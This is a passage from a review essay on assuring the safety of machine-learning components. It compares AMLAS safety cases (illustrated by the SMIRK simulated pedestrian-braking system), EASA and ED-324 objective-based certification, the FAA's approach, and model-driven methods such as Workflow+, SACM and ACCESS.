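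The data argument T has two parts. The first is the claim that the data requirements are good enough, with the justification report M as evidence. The second is the claim that all three datasets meet those requirements, with the validation results S as evidence and the log Q as a record of how the team collected and processed the data. The first claim means only that data meeting the requirements make it *possible* to train a satisfactory model, since no dataset can guarantee one. It is also less firmly supported than the second, because M will usually rest on expert review. For example, the team can easily count the images taken at dusk, but reviewers have to judge whether dusk, sunlight, cloud and street lighting are all the conditions that matter.

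The people who collect the verification data, by contrast, try to break the model by looking for difficult combinations, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. They also have to hide the images from the developers, because a developer who knows about one failing image can usually find a model that gets that image right without fixing the general weakness it revealed.

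### A pedestrian at a crossing

The running example in the AMLAS guidance is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. One of the requirements in E is that, when the car is 50 metres away, the object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing "in their correct position".

The engineers have to define "correct position" in terms of the rectangles that the neural network draws on an image. They therefore write an ML safety requirement that no rectangle may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. The model must also place a person within 5 pixels of the true position and detect people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do both in all the lighting the car will drive in and whatever the person's pose.

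These numbers determine what the data must contain. The images must cover sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting. A requirement on position makes sense only if everyone labels positions the same way, which is difficult when a parked van hides half a pedestrian. One possible rule is to record whichever edge of the person is closest to the road.

The guidance gives no test result for this example, and it doesn't derive 0.93 from any level of risk. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a braking system that a Swedish project built around much the same requirements. The project kept the 93% threshold for pedestrians within 80 metres, and the final system reached 94.4% on the verification data.

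That pass needs some interpretation. The project counted a detection as correct if

IoU = (area where the two rectangles overlap) / (area they cover together)

was at least 0.5. A rectangle that contains the pedestrian and is 10% too large in both dimensions has an IoU of 1/1.21, or about 0.83, so the test was much looser than the 10% rule. The project does have that rule, but as a data requirement on the labels. The 94.4% also counts images without any pedestrian in the denominator. Among images that contain one, the share was 98.0%.

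### SMIRK, a complete safety case in a simulator

The system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians on country roads. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, by compressing it, reconstructing it and measuring how much the result differs from the original. If the detector finds no anomaly, SMIRK brakes. It works only in a simulator, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues believe theirs is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its authors, and they published the code, the data and the argument.

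They used the simulator to generate 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones, for which the car should not brake. They then divided the data by appearance. They trained the model on two men, one woman and a cylinder. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, none of which were in the training data. This is a stronger test than a random split, in which nearly identical frames could appear in both sets.

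Picardi and colleagues proposed a development log because many teams change settings by hand until something works, then cannot explain their choices. In AMLAS, this log, labelled U, is evidence that the type of model, its settings and the training process were appropriate. SMIRK's log records the network's architecture, ten passes through the data in batches of eight, and a confidence threshold of 0.448, above which the network reports a pedestrian. The developers can explain this threshold, though not any individual weight, because they chose it to keep false detections within the required limit on 27,843 validation images.

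The log shows that the choice was deliberate, but its result did not hold on new images. On the verification data, the network alone exceeded the limit on false detections and met the limit only with the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
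| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector that keeps SMIRK from braking for cubes also makes it miss more people. It added 2,762 missed detections, all within 50 metres. About nine in ten were of the construction worker. Missed detections of him rose from 54 to 2,600, probably because nobody in the training data dressed like him, while those of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. SMIRK still meets the overall limits, so the verdict alone does not show that the detector works worst for a person whose job may put him on the road.

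The system tests give some reassurance on this point. From 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, the team selected 25 that cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK started to brake at the earliest possible moment in all of them, including the four with the construction worker, and it never braked for a shape. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit her. Neither collision violates the system safety requirement, which is that SMIRK *commences* braking when a collision is imminent. The requirement itself would have to be judged in the hazard analysis, which AMLAS takes as given.

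All of this evidence comes from a simulator containing only what somebody adds to it. SMIRK's data represent non-pedestrians with five geometric shapes, without the bins, dogs and mailboxes found on real roads. Borg and colleagues regard this lack of variety as a serious limit on their results. They also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all the shapes another, simpler one. They state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

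### Claims about test data in a notebook

SMIRK's labels were correct by construction because they came from the simulator. With photographs, people have to find the labelling errors. This work usually falls to data scientists, who seldom use assurance-case tools. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents pyAC, a framework that puts the assurance argument into Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with code and its output.

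In the example, the top claim is that the team has reduced defects in its test data as far as is reasonably practicable. One sub-claim is that the team has considered the effect of labels that don't match the images. A "measure" under this sub-claim is to find and correct wrong labels. A "blueprint" is one step-by-step way to do this, here with a statistical technique that flags suspicious labels. When a data scientist runs the blueprint on a set of traffic-sign images, the notebook becomes the evidence. It stores the versions of the data and the model and has a place for a written conclusion, which the claim then refers to.

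An assessor can therefore go from the claim to the code that produced the evidence and run it again, which is a more exact link than a report in a folder. Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate it on this one example. They did not run a user study or measure whether data scientists find more errors or work faster. The conclusion they print has dots where the numbers of suspicious and wrong labels should be.

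The technique can also inflate the score if the team flags labels by looking for disagreement with the model under test. The team will then correct the wrong labels that count against the model and overlook those the model agrees with, so the score rises partly because of how the team searched. The notebook alone won't show this, so an assessor should ask which model the team used to flag labels.

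### Extensions and criticism since 2025

AMLAS assumes that a team can collect a dataset before training. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, so its actions determine which data it sees. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case and keeps the six stages. It replaces datasets N, O and P with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The four data qualities now apply largely to the simulator, which has to reproduce real physics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply the kind of sensor input the finished system will receive (relevance). For balance, the training plan has to make the program explore and return to situations where appropriate.

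The example is a delivery vehicle that must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6 and avoid an obstacle. The collision requirement is that the vehicle will not collide on any mission "with probability of 0.1". This presumably means that it may collide on at most one mission in ten, but the wording can be read in other ways. The stage 2 requirements review is meant to catch such ambiguities before an independent team has to test the requirement.

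*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes AMLAS for concentrating on development, saying too little about systems that keep learning in service, and lacking tools to manage evidence and generate safety cases. The point about operation seems fair, since Hawkins and colleagues require monitoring after deployment but refer readers elsewhere for the argument that the component stays safe. Tools would also help, since SMIRK needed all 34 items for one pedestrian on an empty road. Much of this work is still manual. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers models that turn camera images and written instructions into driving actions, lists AMLAS among the recent methods and places itself close to earlier work that built safety cases by hand.

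### Can a team fill in the template without learning anything?

A team could write "data augmentation ensures robustness" in the template's blanks, attach a report and have a diagram that looks finished. Picardi and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that templates alone don't specify what evidence a project needs or how to produce it, so they added a process. But a team can also follow a process mechanically and write a justification report that contains only assertions.

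The best reply is that explicit claims let other people find the gaps, and SMIRK offers two examples. One of its requirements allows the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The system does so in 2.3% of them, which fails the requirement as written but passes in the results table, where the limit is 3%. The network alone would have met either limit, at 0.13%, so the anomaly detector again accounts for the failure. One of the two limits may be a misprint, but the team has to say which.

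The other gap is in the matrix that links SMIRK's ML requirements to its data requirements. The matrix has no column for the requirement that the dataset contain negative examples, meaning things that are not pedestrians. No safety requirement therefore leads to it, although the project considers negative examples the weakest part of its data.

A reader can find both gaps without running the model or inspecting its weights, which is an advantage over a bare statement that verification succeeded. But the paper still contains the mismatch between 1% and 3%, and it concludes that the system met all its requirements. The template made the error visible, but finding it still required someone to compare two tables.

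Reviewers also need access, which is harder to get outside a research project. Even in this one, the industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and the team largely removed the record of which partner contributed what. A reader can trace SMIRK's evidence to individual changes in a public repository, but often not to the organisation that made them.

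## Third view: the developer meets objectives set by a standard

Aviation regulators and aerospace standards committees hold that a developer may implement a model after meeting a prescribed list of objectives and passing a review of the results. Each objective states something the developer must achieve, for example that the test data are independent of the training data. The list is stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. The developer doesn't have to argue that meeting the objectives makes the aircraft safe, because the committee that chose them has in principle already settled that.

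Aviation regulators already approve conventional software this way. Engineers give each piece of software a development assurance level from A to E. At level A a failure could cause a crash, at level C it could noticeably increase the crew's workload or injure someone on board, and at level E it has no effect on safety. DO-178C lists the objectives that apply at each level.

EASA extended this approach to machine learning in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The levels in its title belong to a separate scale, in which Level 1 AI assists a human and Level 2 AI works in a team with one. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives but not yet definitive guidance. Developers can use it to prepare for approval until binding rules exist.

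### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. Going down the left side, they refine aircraft requirements into requirements for a system, then for its software, and finally into code. Going up the right side, they test the code, the software and the system, each against the requirements at the same level on the left.

A single V doesn't suit machine learning, because the team builds and tests the model twice, once in the training framework and once on the aircraft's computer. EASA's life cycle therefore has two Vs side by side, which form a W:

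- In the first V, the team writes requirements for the model and its data, prepares the data and trains the model. It then verifies the trained model.
- In the second V, the team implements the model on the target platform and verifies the result, which EASA calls the "inference model". It then integrates the model with the rest of the system and tests the whole against the original requirements.

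Preconditions for implementation belong at the middle peak of the W, where the first V ends and the second begins. EASA's diagrams also include arrows leading backwards, because poor test results may send the team back to collect more data. The conventional parts of the system go through their own V at the same time.

In EASA's diagram, the usual methods of development assurance apply above a dotted line, and the developer needs learning assurance below it. Learning assurance should give confidence that the trained model performs as intended, handles unseen inputs, and is robust.

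### From the data to the implemented model

One of EASA's use cases is a visual landing system, so the example here is a model that finds the runway in a camera image. The developer begins with a plan that proposes a way to meet each objective, called a means of compliance. EASA suggests some means that it expects to accept, but two teams can meet the same objective differently.

The table follows one chain of objectives across the W. The data objectives (DA and DM) come from EASA's paper, and the learning objectives (LM) follow the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues. The last column gives the item that would normally serve as proof.

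| Objective | What the developer does | Item that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Defines the model's ODD and traces it to the conditions in which the whole system operates | List of ODD parameters and their ranges |
| DA-04 | Sets quality requirements for the data | Data quality requirements |
| DM-01 | Collects data that fit the ODD, from identified sources | Record of data sources |
| DM-06 | Divides the data into training, validation and test datasets | The three datasets, with a record of the division |
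| DM-07 | Checks the data against the requirements | Data verification report |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Chooses performance measures and tests the model on independent data | Test report for the trained model |
| LM-04 | Calculates a limit on the model's error on new inputs | Generalization bound and its derivation |
| LM-06 | Shows that changes made for the aircraft's computer don't degrade the model | Record of the changes and their effects |
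| Inference model verification | Tests the implemented model | Test report for the implemented model |

EASA's "test dataset" is the verification dataset from the earlier sections. The team uses it for both the trained model and the implemented model, and can therefore compare the two reports directly.

The ODD in DA-03 may be narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates. For example, an aircraft might be allowed to land in fog although the runway model's ODD excludes fog. EASA permits this, but the developer has to write requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Otherwise the model would keep reporting runways in fog, and the crew would have no warning that nobody had tested it in those conditions.

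#### Checking whether the data are complete

For DM-07, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each, much as the AMLAS guidance counts combinations of road sign, weather and time of day. The count shows which cells are empty, but not which of those are dangerous.

Another suggestion is principal component analysis, which compresses the many numbers describing each image into two or three that people can plot. Clusters or empty areas in the plot may reveal gaps in the data, but the plot can look evenly filled if a gap lies along a dimension that the compression discarded. EASA accepts that no single method is enough, and says that checking completeness usually takes extensive expert work and judgement. Whether a developer has met the shared objective therefore still depends on who judges it.

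#### How strictness varies with the assurance level

Dataset independence is an example of scaling. EASA expects strict separation between the test data and the data used in training at higher levels, but it might accept some overlap for a low-criticality application.

The effect of an overlap is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose a share q of the test images also appeared in training, and the model has memorized them perfectly. If its real error rate on new images is e, the test will show

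measured error = (1 − q) × e

With q = 10% and e = 10%, the team measures 9%, which might be tolerable for a system that only gives advice. With q = 50%, it measures 5%, which makes the model look twice as good as it is.

Scaling also applies to tools. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it can be relied on) if someone independently verifies everything it produces. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the same principle for training software, where a developer has to qualify the training environment only when claiming credit for it. The preferred approach is to base assurance mainly on the finished model.

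#### What a generalization bound depends on

A test report gives the error on the images in the test dataset, but the aircraft will meet different ones. LM-04 is about that difference. In the simplest version, the team tests the model on n images and measures an error rate ê. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate e then satisfies

e ≤ ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A model that gets 1% of the test images wrong should therefore get less than about 2.2% wrong in operation. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images.

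The formula assumes that the images are independent and come from the same conditions as those the aircraft's camera will capture in service. Both assumptions are hard to ensure. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 1,800 nearly identical images in the last minute of an approach, so 10,000 images could come from six landings. If the dataset contains no images taken in low winter sun, the bound does not apply to those conditions. EASA therefore treats a complete and representative dataset as a prerequisite for deriving the bound. If a reviewer later finds a gap in the DM-07 report, the LM-04 result is no longer supported, even though its arithmetic is correct.

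#### Requirements that appear during development

Some requirements appear only when engineers start building the model. For example, they might shrink each camera image to fit the aircraft's processor and discover that a runway more than five kilometres away is too small for the model to find. They then add a requirement that the system shall use the model only within five kilometres of the runway. This limit does not come from any requirement on the aircraft, so engineers cannot trace it to a higher-level requirement.

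Aviation engineers call this a derived requirement. Under DA-08 and DA-09, the developer must pass every such requirement to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, and document any effect on their work. Those people may find that five kilometres leaves the crew too little time to react. These two objectives matter because they require the safety analysis to account for a decision made during training.

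### ED-324 and the machine learning constituent

ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983, is the industry's counterpart to the paper EASA wrote as a regulator. The joint committee that wrote the statement of concerns about existing standards is preparing ED-324, which also uses the W-shaped life cycle.

In this view, the unit of assurance is the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE define this as a bounded set of one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance. The data processing belongs inside the boundary because a model can fail even when its weights are correct. If the training software divides each pixel value by 255 and the aircraft's software does not, every input is 255 times too large, and checking only the weights would not reveal the error.

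A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of a single piece. It marks where conventional system engineering ends and the learning process begins. The conventional standards still apply on both sides of that point, and DO-178C covers the code that runs the model.

According to the committee's presentation of August 2025, the draft of the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. For airborne items, the highest assurance level it covers is C, with corresponding limits for air traffic equipment on the ground. A developer must first do the usual hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. For example, a model that gives the runway's position is out of scope if a wrong position could cause a crash, unless something else in the system would prevent the crash. The draft also leaves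 out information security and human factors.

#### Still a draft in October 2026

ED-324 has no final text yet, so the limits in the 2025 draft could still change. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026. When it set that date, a first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, a public consultation was under way, and a second ballot was planned for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. The committee's web page, *WG-114*, shows it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. That date may not be exact, because the page also gives 31 December as the date of documents that the committee published on other days.

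The rules that would refer to such a standard are also unfinished. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that they cover both supervised and unsupervised learning. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

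In June 2026 EASA also published a draft third issue of its concept paper. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3, where no human may be present during the operation. Comments were due by 12 August, so the 2024 issue is still the latest final issue.

These timetables don't fit together well. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA's main worry about ED-324 was whether it would arrive in time to support the rules, and that worry now looks justified. The scopes also differ. A developer who uses unsupervised learning would come under EASA's proposed specifications but get no help from the first issue of ED-324. Until both are finished, EASA approves applications case by case, using special conditions based on the concept paper. It initially accepts only machine-learning constituents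 that contain no items at level A or B.

### The FAA's position

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked in the opposite order. Under its 2024 roadmap, developers use existing certification processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and the FAA resolves new problems project by project. It prefers to start with functions whose failure would do little harm and models that do not learn in service.

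Its best-known trial involves a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins sent the FAA a description of the network, its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on what would count as compliance and recorded this in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can certify a neural network. One of them works for Collins, and altitude advice is an easy case, but the trial shows that a developer and a regulator can agree on the evidence without waiting for a new standard.

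The FAA is concerned that the draft of ED-324 emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the model that flies. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, statistical confidence in the output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data behind the model. The FAA expects developers to write requirements on these characteristics for each system and to show that the deployed system meets them.

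This seems a fair criticism of any list that a developer could satisfy mainly with plans and records. A complete history of a dataset doesn't show that the model can find a runway. But tests on the deployed model depend on the quality of their data, which is why the FAA's list includes data completeness. EASA's objectives also include tests of both the trained and the implemented model, so the disagreement is more about emphasis than about whether to test.

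In June 2026 the FAA's research programme released *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026). It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, going further than the roadmap, which prefers existing ones. It also assesses run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor watches the system during flight and a backup takes over if something goes wrong. The report is research and doesn't change FAA policy. The work it covers ended in September 2024, almost a year before the committee presented the draft of ED-324 in August 2025.

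### Similar links for cars and under the EU AI Act

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It works alongside existing vehicle safety standards and covers safety requirements for the AI, the life cycle of its datasets, and verification. It also calls for an assurance argument that connects the results to the claim that the AI is safe enough, so it combines prescribed activities with the kind of argument that AMLAS produces.

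The EU AI Act legally requires some of these links. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must prepare technical documentation that describes where the training data came from, how they were labelled and how the provider tested the system. The documentation must include signed and dated test reports. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the start dates for the high-risk duties have moved to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

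Those dates don't directly apply to a runway model, because the Act reaches aircraft, cars and trains through the EU's separate laws for each sector. For aviation, it amends the basic aviation regulation. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Waller shows in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight correspond to objectives in EASA's ethics assessment, such as avoiding unfair bias in the data. A developer who can already trace a trained model to its datasets and test reports should be able to reuse most of that record.

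### The case for a common list

The strongest reason to prescribe objectives is that everyone knows them in advance. A small company doesn't have to invent a theory of why its model is safe, and a reviewer can see at once that a report is missing. Two reviewers looking at different aircraft can ask for the same things. When a safety argument is written for one project, the reviewer must first understand it, and may easily overlook a missing claim.

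A common list of objectives also makes it easier to certify an aircraft in more than one jurisdiction. The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, so a developer can prepare one set of software evidence for both. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that ED-324 will do the same for machine learning, and warn that duplicated certification could make the technology too expensive to use. The list can also include ideas from the other views, and the committee considered AMLAS when it developed the standard.

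### Reasons that stay implicit

The main objection is that the developer can meet every objective without anyone writing down why that makes the model safe enough for this particular aircraft. For example, the generalization bound is worthless if the data are incomplete, but a compliance table doesn't record that dependency. It lists the data and the bound in separate rows, each with a report and a tick. In a GSN diagram, the completeness of the data would be an assumption attached to the claim, where a reviewer could challenge it. The risk is greater for an unusual project, because the committee chose the objectives with typical projects in mind and might not have foreseen what makes this one dangerous.

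EASA seems aware of this. Its 2026 conference paper advises authorities to consider the themes of its framework together rather than as separate checklists. It also suggests asking each applicant how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. That is the right question, and a developer who has only a compliance table will find it hard to answer.

In their August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE explain that the draft addresses safety at the level of the whole system. The hazard assessment at that level determines how serious a failure would be, which determines the objectives and the evidence required. System requirements govern the model's performance and its data. The first issue is limited to level C and to models that don't learn in service, to guard against what nobody yet understands about the technology. On this account, the safety assessment already contains the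 reasoning, so a second argument about the model would partly repeat it.

This answers part of the objection, because the limit on assurance levels reduces the harm that a missing reason could cause, and the rule on derived requirements gives safety assessors a way to learn what happened during training. But the committee goes too far in describing safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, met its overall limit on missed pedestrians, but almost all the misses involved one construction worker. A threshold is a good safety requirement only if someone has a reason to think the errors it allows are harmless, and testing against the threshold cannot provide that reason.

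The committee is also preparing a supporting-information document for ED-324, targeted for June 2027, and a separate document on use cases. These would be natural places to explain the reason for each objective, but a developer who starts as soon as the standard appears may have to work for some months without them.

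## Fourth view: the data flow is modelled first and the argument derived from it

A compliance table doesn't record how one item depends on another. Diskin, Annable and colleagues (2019), in *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance*, find a similar problem in GSN diagrams, which name items but leave most of the connections between them implicit. They want engineers to start with an exact description of the development activities, their inputs and outputs, and the relations that must hold between those inputs and outputs, and then derive the safety argument from it.

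Workflow+ is an approach for safety-critical systems in general, and its example contains no trained model. It suits machine learning because so many claims in that field are about relations between items. For instance, a test score is good evidence only if the test images are related in the right way to the training images.

### Processes, data flow and argument

A Workflow+ description has three layers. For the model that reads British road signs, they might look like this:

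- The process layer contains the activities and their order: collect images, divide them, train the model, verify it.
- The data-flow layer contains the items: training dataset T, verification dataset V, trained model M and test report Z. It also links an activity's outputs back to its inputs, which is the "plus" in the name. The report Z, for example, has a link to the model and the dataset that the team used for the test.
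- The argument layer contains constraints, which are conditions on the items and links, and the claims that engineers derive from them.

Here is a small derivation for the road-sign model:

trainingData(M) = T

T ∩ V = ∅

testedModel(Z) = M and testData(Z) = V

therefore trainingData(M) ∩ testData(Z) = ∅

The derived claim is that the test used no image that the model had seen in training. Engineers derive it once, for the general workflow, and it holds for every project whose records satisfy the three constraints. If Z is a report on last week's model, the third constraint fails and a tool can flag the failure, even though nothing is wrong with either dataset.

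On this view, a system is acceptably safe if the developer's safety process is well defined for systems of that kind and the developer carried it out well for this one. Engineers check the execution by comparing the project's records with the workflow. They check the workflow itself by comparing it with another that represents the relevant standards and expert knowledge. Diskin and colleagues left the exact rules for that second comparison to future work and had not started to build a tool.

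Workflow+ also does not allow loops among activities. A team that retrains its model could presumably record each round as a separate run through the workflow, with its own versions of T, M and Z.

### The complaint about argument diagrams

Diskin and colleagues tested their view on an example that had been in the GSN community standard since 2011. It argues that a control system with three hazards is safe. One branch claims that the developers have dealt with every identified hazard, and the other that they developed the protection systems properly. When Diskin and colleagues added the missing data flow, they found several faults:

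- The two branches look separate, but the hazard branch relies on the other one. It uses fault tree analysis to calculate how likely a hazard is, and that analysis takes the protection system as an input. A badly developed protection system would therefore undermine both branches.
- The assumption that the team has identified all hazards is in the wrong place. It belongs at the step from "every *identified* hazard" to "the system is safe".
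- A single reference to fault tree analysis supports the claims about two hazards. The team has to run the analysis separately for each, and could get one right and the other wrong.

These are real faults, and nobody had corrected them in eight years. But the example was mainly meant to illustrate the symbols, as Diskin and colleagues accept, and GSN users can repair it. Fixing the misplaced assumption takes only one extra strategy. GSN can express the correct argument but doesn't help anyone notice the wrong one. One example rebuilt by advocates of a rival method is weak evidence of how often real assurance cases contain such faults.

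Diskin and colleagues also object that many steps in GSN only look like logic. For example, "If the developers have found every hazard and protected the system against each, the system is safe" is true by the definition of a hazard. The informative claim is that this particular hazard analysis, properly done, finds every hazard. That claim needs a justification from experience, which GSN allows but does not require. They conclude that GSN "does not fulfil its promises", and that safety cases written in it "fake logical inference" and so create false confidence.

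That verdict seems too harsh. They admit that the formal derivation in Workflow+ doesn't supply the justification either, and a company could require a justification at every step of its GSN diagrams. The complaint about missing data flow is more convincing, though it applies less to AMLAS, whose guidance lists the lettered items each stage consumes and produces.

### One claim, worked both ways

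Take the claim that the verification data are independent of the training data. In GSN it could have these elements:

- Goal: the verification data are independent of the training data.
- Context: training dataset version 3, verification dataset version 2.
- Solution: the data independence report.

The diagram is easy to read, but everything depends on what the report's writer checked. To write a constraint instead, an engineer has to decide what "independent" means. It might mean that no file is in both datasets. But a car records many nearly identical pictures of one sign as it drives past, so a better constraint uses the number of the recording trip:

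trip(v) ≠ trip(t) for every image v in V and every image t in T

A tool can check this in moments and repeat the check whenever a dataset changes.

| Problem | Goal with a report | No shared file | No shared trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same file is in both datasets | caught if the reviewer looked for it | caught | caught |
| Frames taken a second apart are in different datasets | caught if the reviewer thought of it | missed | caught |
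| Someone adds copies of verification images to T after the review | missed until the next review | caught at the next check | caught if the copies keep their trip numbers |
| Two cars photographed the same sign in different months | caught if the reviewer thought of it | missed | missed |
| Developers studied the failures on V and adjusted the model to fix them | caught if the reviewer asked them | missed | missed |

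The engineers could add a constraint on the location of each sign and another on who may open the verification dataset. Somebody has to think of each problem first, as they would for a good report, but the constraint then applies to every later version.

A constraint can also be satisfied trivially. If the verification dataset V is empty, it shares no trip with T and so meets the independence constraint. Workflow+ prevents this by also specifying how many of each element there must be, here at least one image in V and exactly one trip number per image.

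The records may be wrong. Suppose the team started from a network that another company had trained on public photographs, some of which are now in V. If the project's records list only T as training data, every constraint passes even though the conclusion is false. A reviewer who knows how people usually build image classifiers might ask about earlier training, but a tool will not detect the overlap unless the workflow includes that training.

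Constraints are best for consistency checks that people do badly. Two short constraints would have caught the untraced data requirement and the mismatched limits in SMIRK's safety case: every data requirement must trace to at least one requirement on the model, and every limit in the results must equal the limit in the requirement.

### Arguments that refer to the items themselves

People who prefer to start from the argument reply that it can be connected to the data instead of being replaced. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is an Object Management Group standard for storing assurance cases in a form that software can process. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) explain SACM 2.0, which they helped to write. They are also originators of GSN, but concede that it describes evidence in ordinary language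 with no built-in link to the actual item.

A SACM assurance case can hold claims and entries for a dataset, the activity that produced it and the people involved. A word in a claim can also refer to an item. For example, in "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated", the term H1 can carry a query that fetches its entry from the project's hazard log.

Their case study joins the assurance cases for the on-board and trackside parts of the European Train Control System into one. It includes only the top-level claims, so it shows how to combine arguments but not how well the links to evidence work. SACM also does not specify how tools should refer to outside files. An engineer could label a relationship between T and V "independent", and SACM alone would not test whether the label is true.

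*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds such tests. Each piece of evidence in the argument can refer to a file and include a rule that the file must satisfy. When an engineer evaluates the assurance case, the tool opens the files, checks them against the rules and marks the evidence that fails. The tool could check the trip constraint in the same way.

They applied the method to an underwater vehicle that carries out maintenance in an enclosed pond. Its safety controller must slow the vehicle to 0.1 metres per second near a fixed obstacle. One rule searches a diagram of the controller's behaviour for the conditions that trigger the cautious mode. Another piece of evidence is a proof, which the proof assistant Isabelle checks, that the controller can't get stuck.

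A further rule reads a spreadsheet of component failures for the power supply of the vehicle's proximity sensor. In failures per billion hours, the safety-related parts have a total rate of 129, of which 8.5 could violate the safety goal without any mechanism catching them. The rule computes

1 − 8.5/129 = 0.934

and passes, because the target is 0.9. Most of the total comes from a microcontroller with a rate of 100, and the spreadsheet assumes that error correction catches 99% of its memory failures. With 90% instead, the uncovered rate would be 17.5, the result 0.864, and the rule would fail. The tool does the arithmetic reliably but has no means of knowing whether 99% is right.

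The rules need review too. Wei and colleagues say the rule for the cautious mode checks transitions t4, t5 and t6 in the diagram, but their printed code looks up t4, t6 and t7. This may be only a slip in the paper, but a similar slip in a project could produce a reassuring result from checking the wrong part of the diagram.

Three engineers also used the method to develop the same two subsystems, one with documents only, one with general modelling tools and one with the dedicated tool. For a power supply unit they took 505, 262 and 87 minutes respectively, although the 505 excludes the last two steps. A saving is plausible because the tool automates much of the checking, but with only one engineer in each condition, the differences could be due to the engineers rather than the tools. Nobody measured the quality of the resulting arguments.

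### Arguments that a machine can check

Software can also check the argument itself. An earlier paper, *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014), comes close to the Workflow+ idea of deriving the argument. It describes a tool that generates an assurance case from a model of the system's architecture, a set of logical rules and the results of other formal analyses. The tool is meant to keep the argument consistent with the design as it changes during development.

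ACCESS can translate a finished case into Isabelle/SACM, a version of SACM inside the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle can then find, for example, a claim that still has no support. However, most claims remain English sentences in the translation, and Isabelle can't check whether one follows from another.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) automates a different part of the work, producing formal verification results for robot software and inserting them into the assurance case. That software is written by people, but a proof of local robustness for a trained model could serve as evidence in the same way. The machine would then check that the proof is valid for this version of the model, but someone would still have to justify the choice of robustness radius.

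### What no constraint can settle

Showing that the data represent the operating conditions is harder than showing independence. A tool can count the images for each condition on a list, as in the AMLAS data requirements, but the count doesn't show whether the list is complete.

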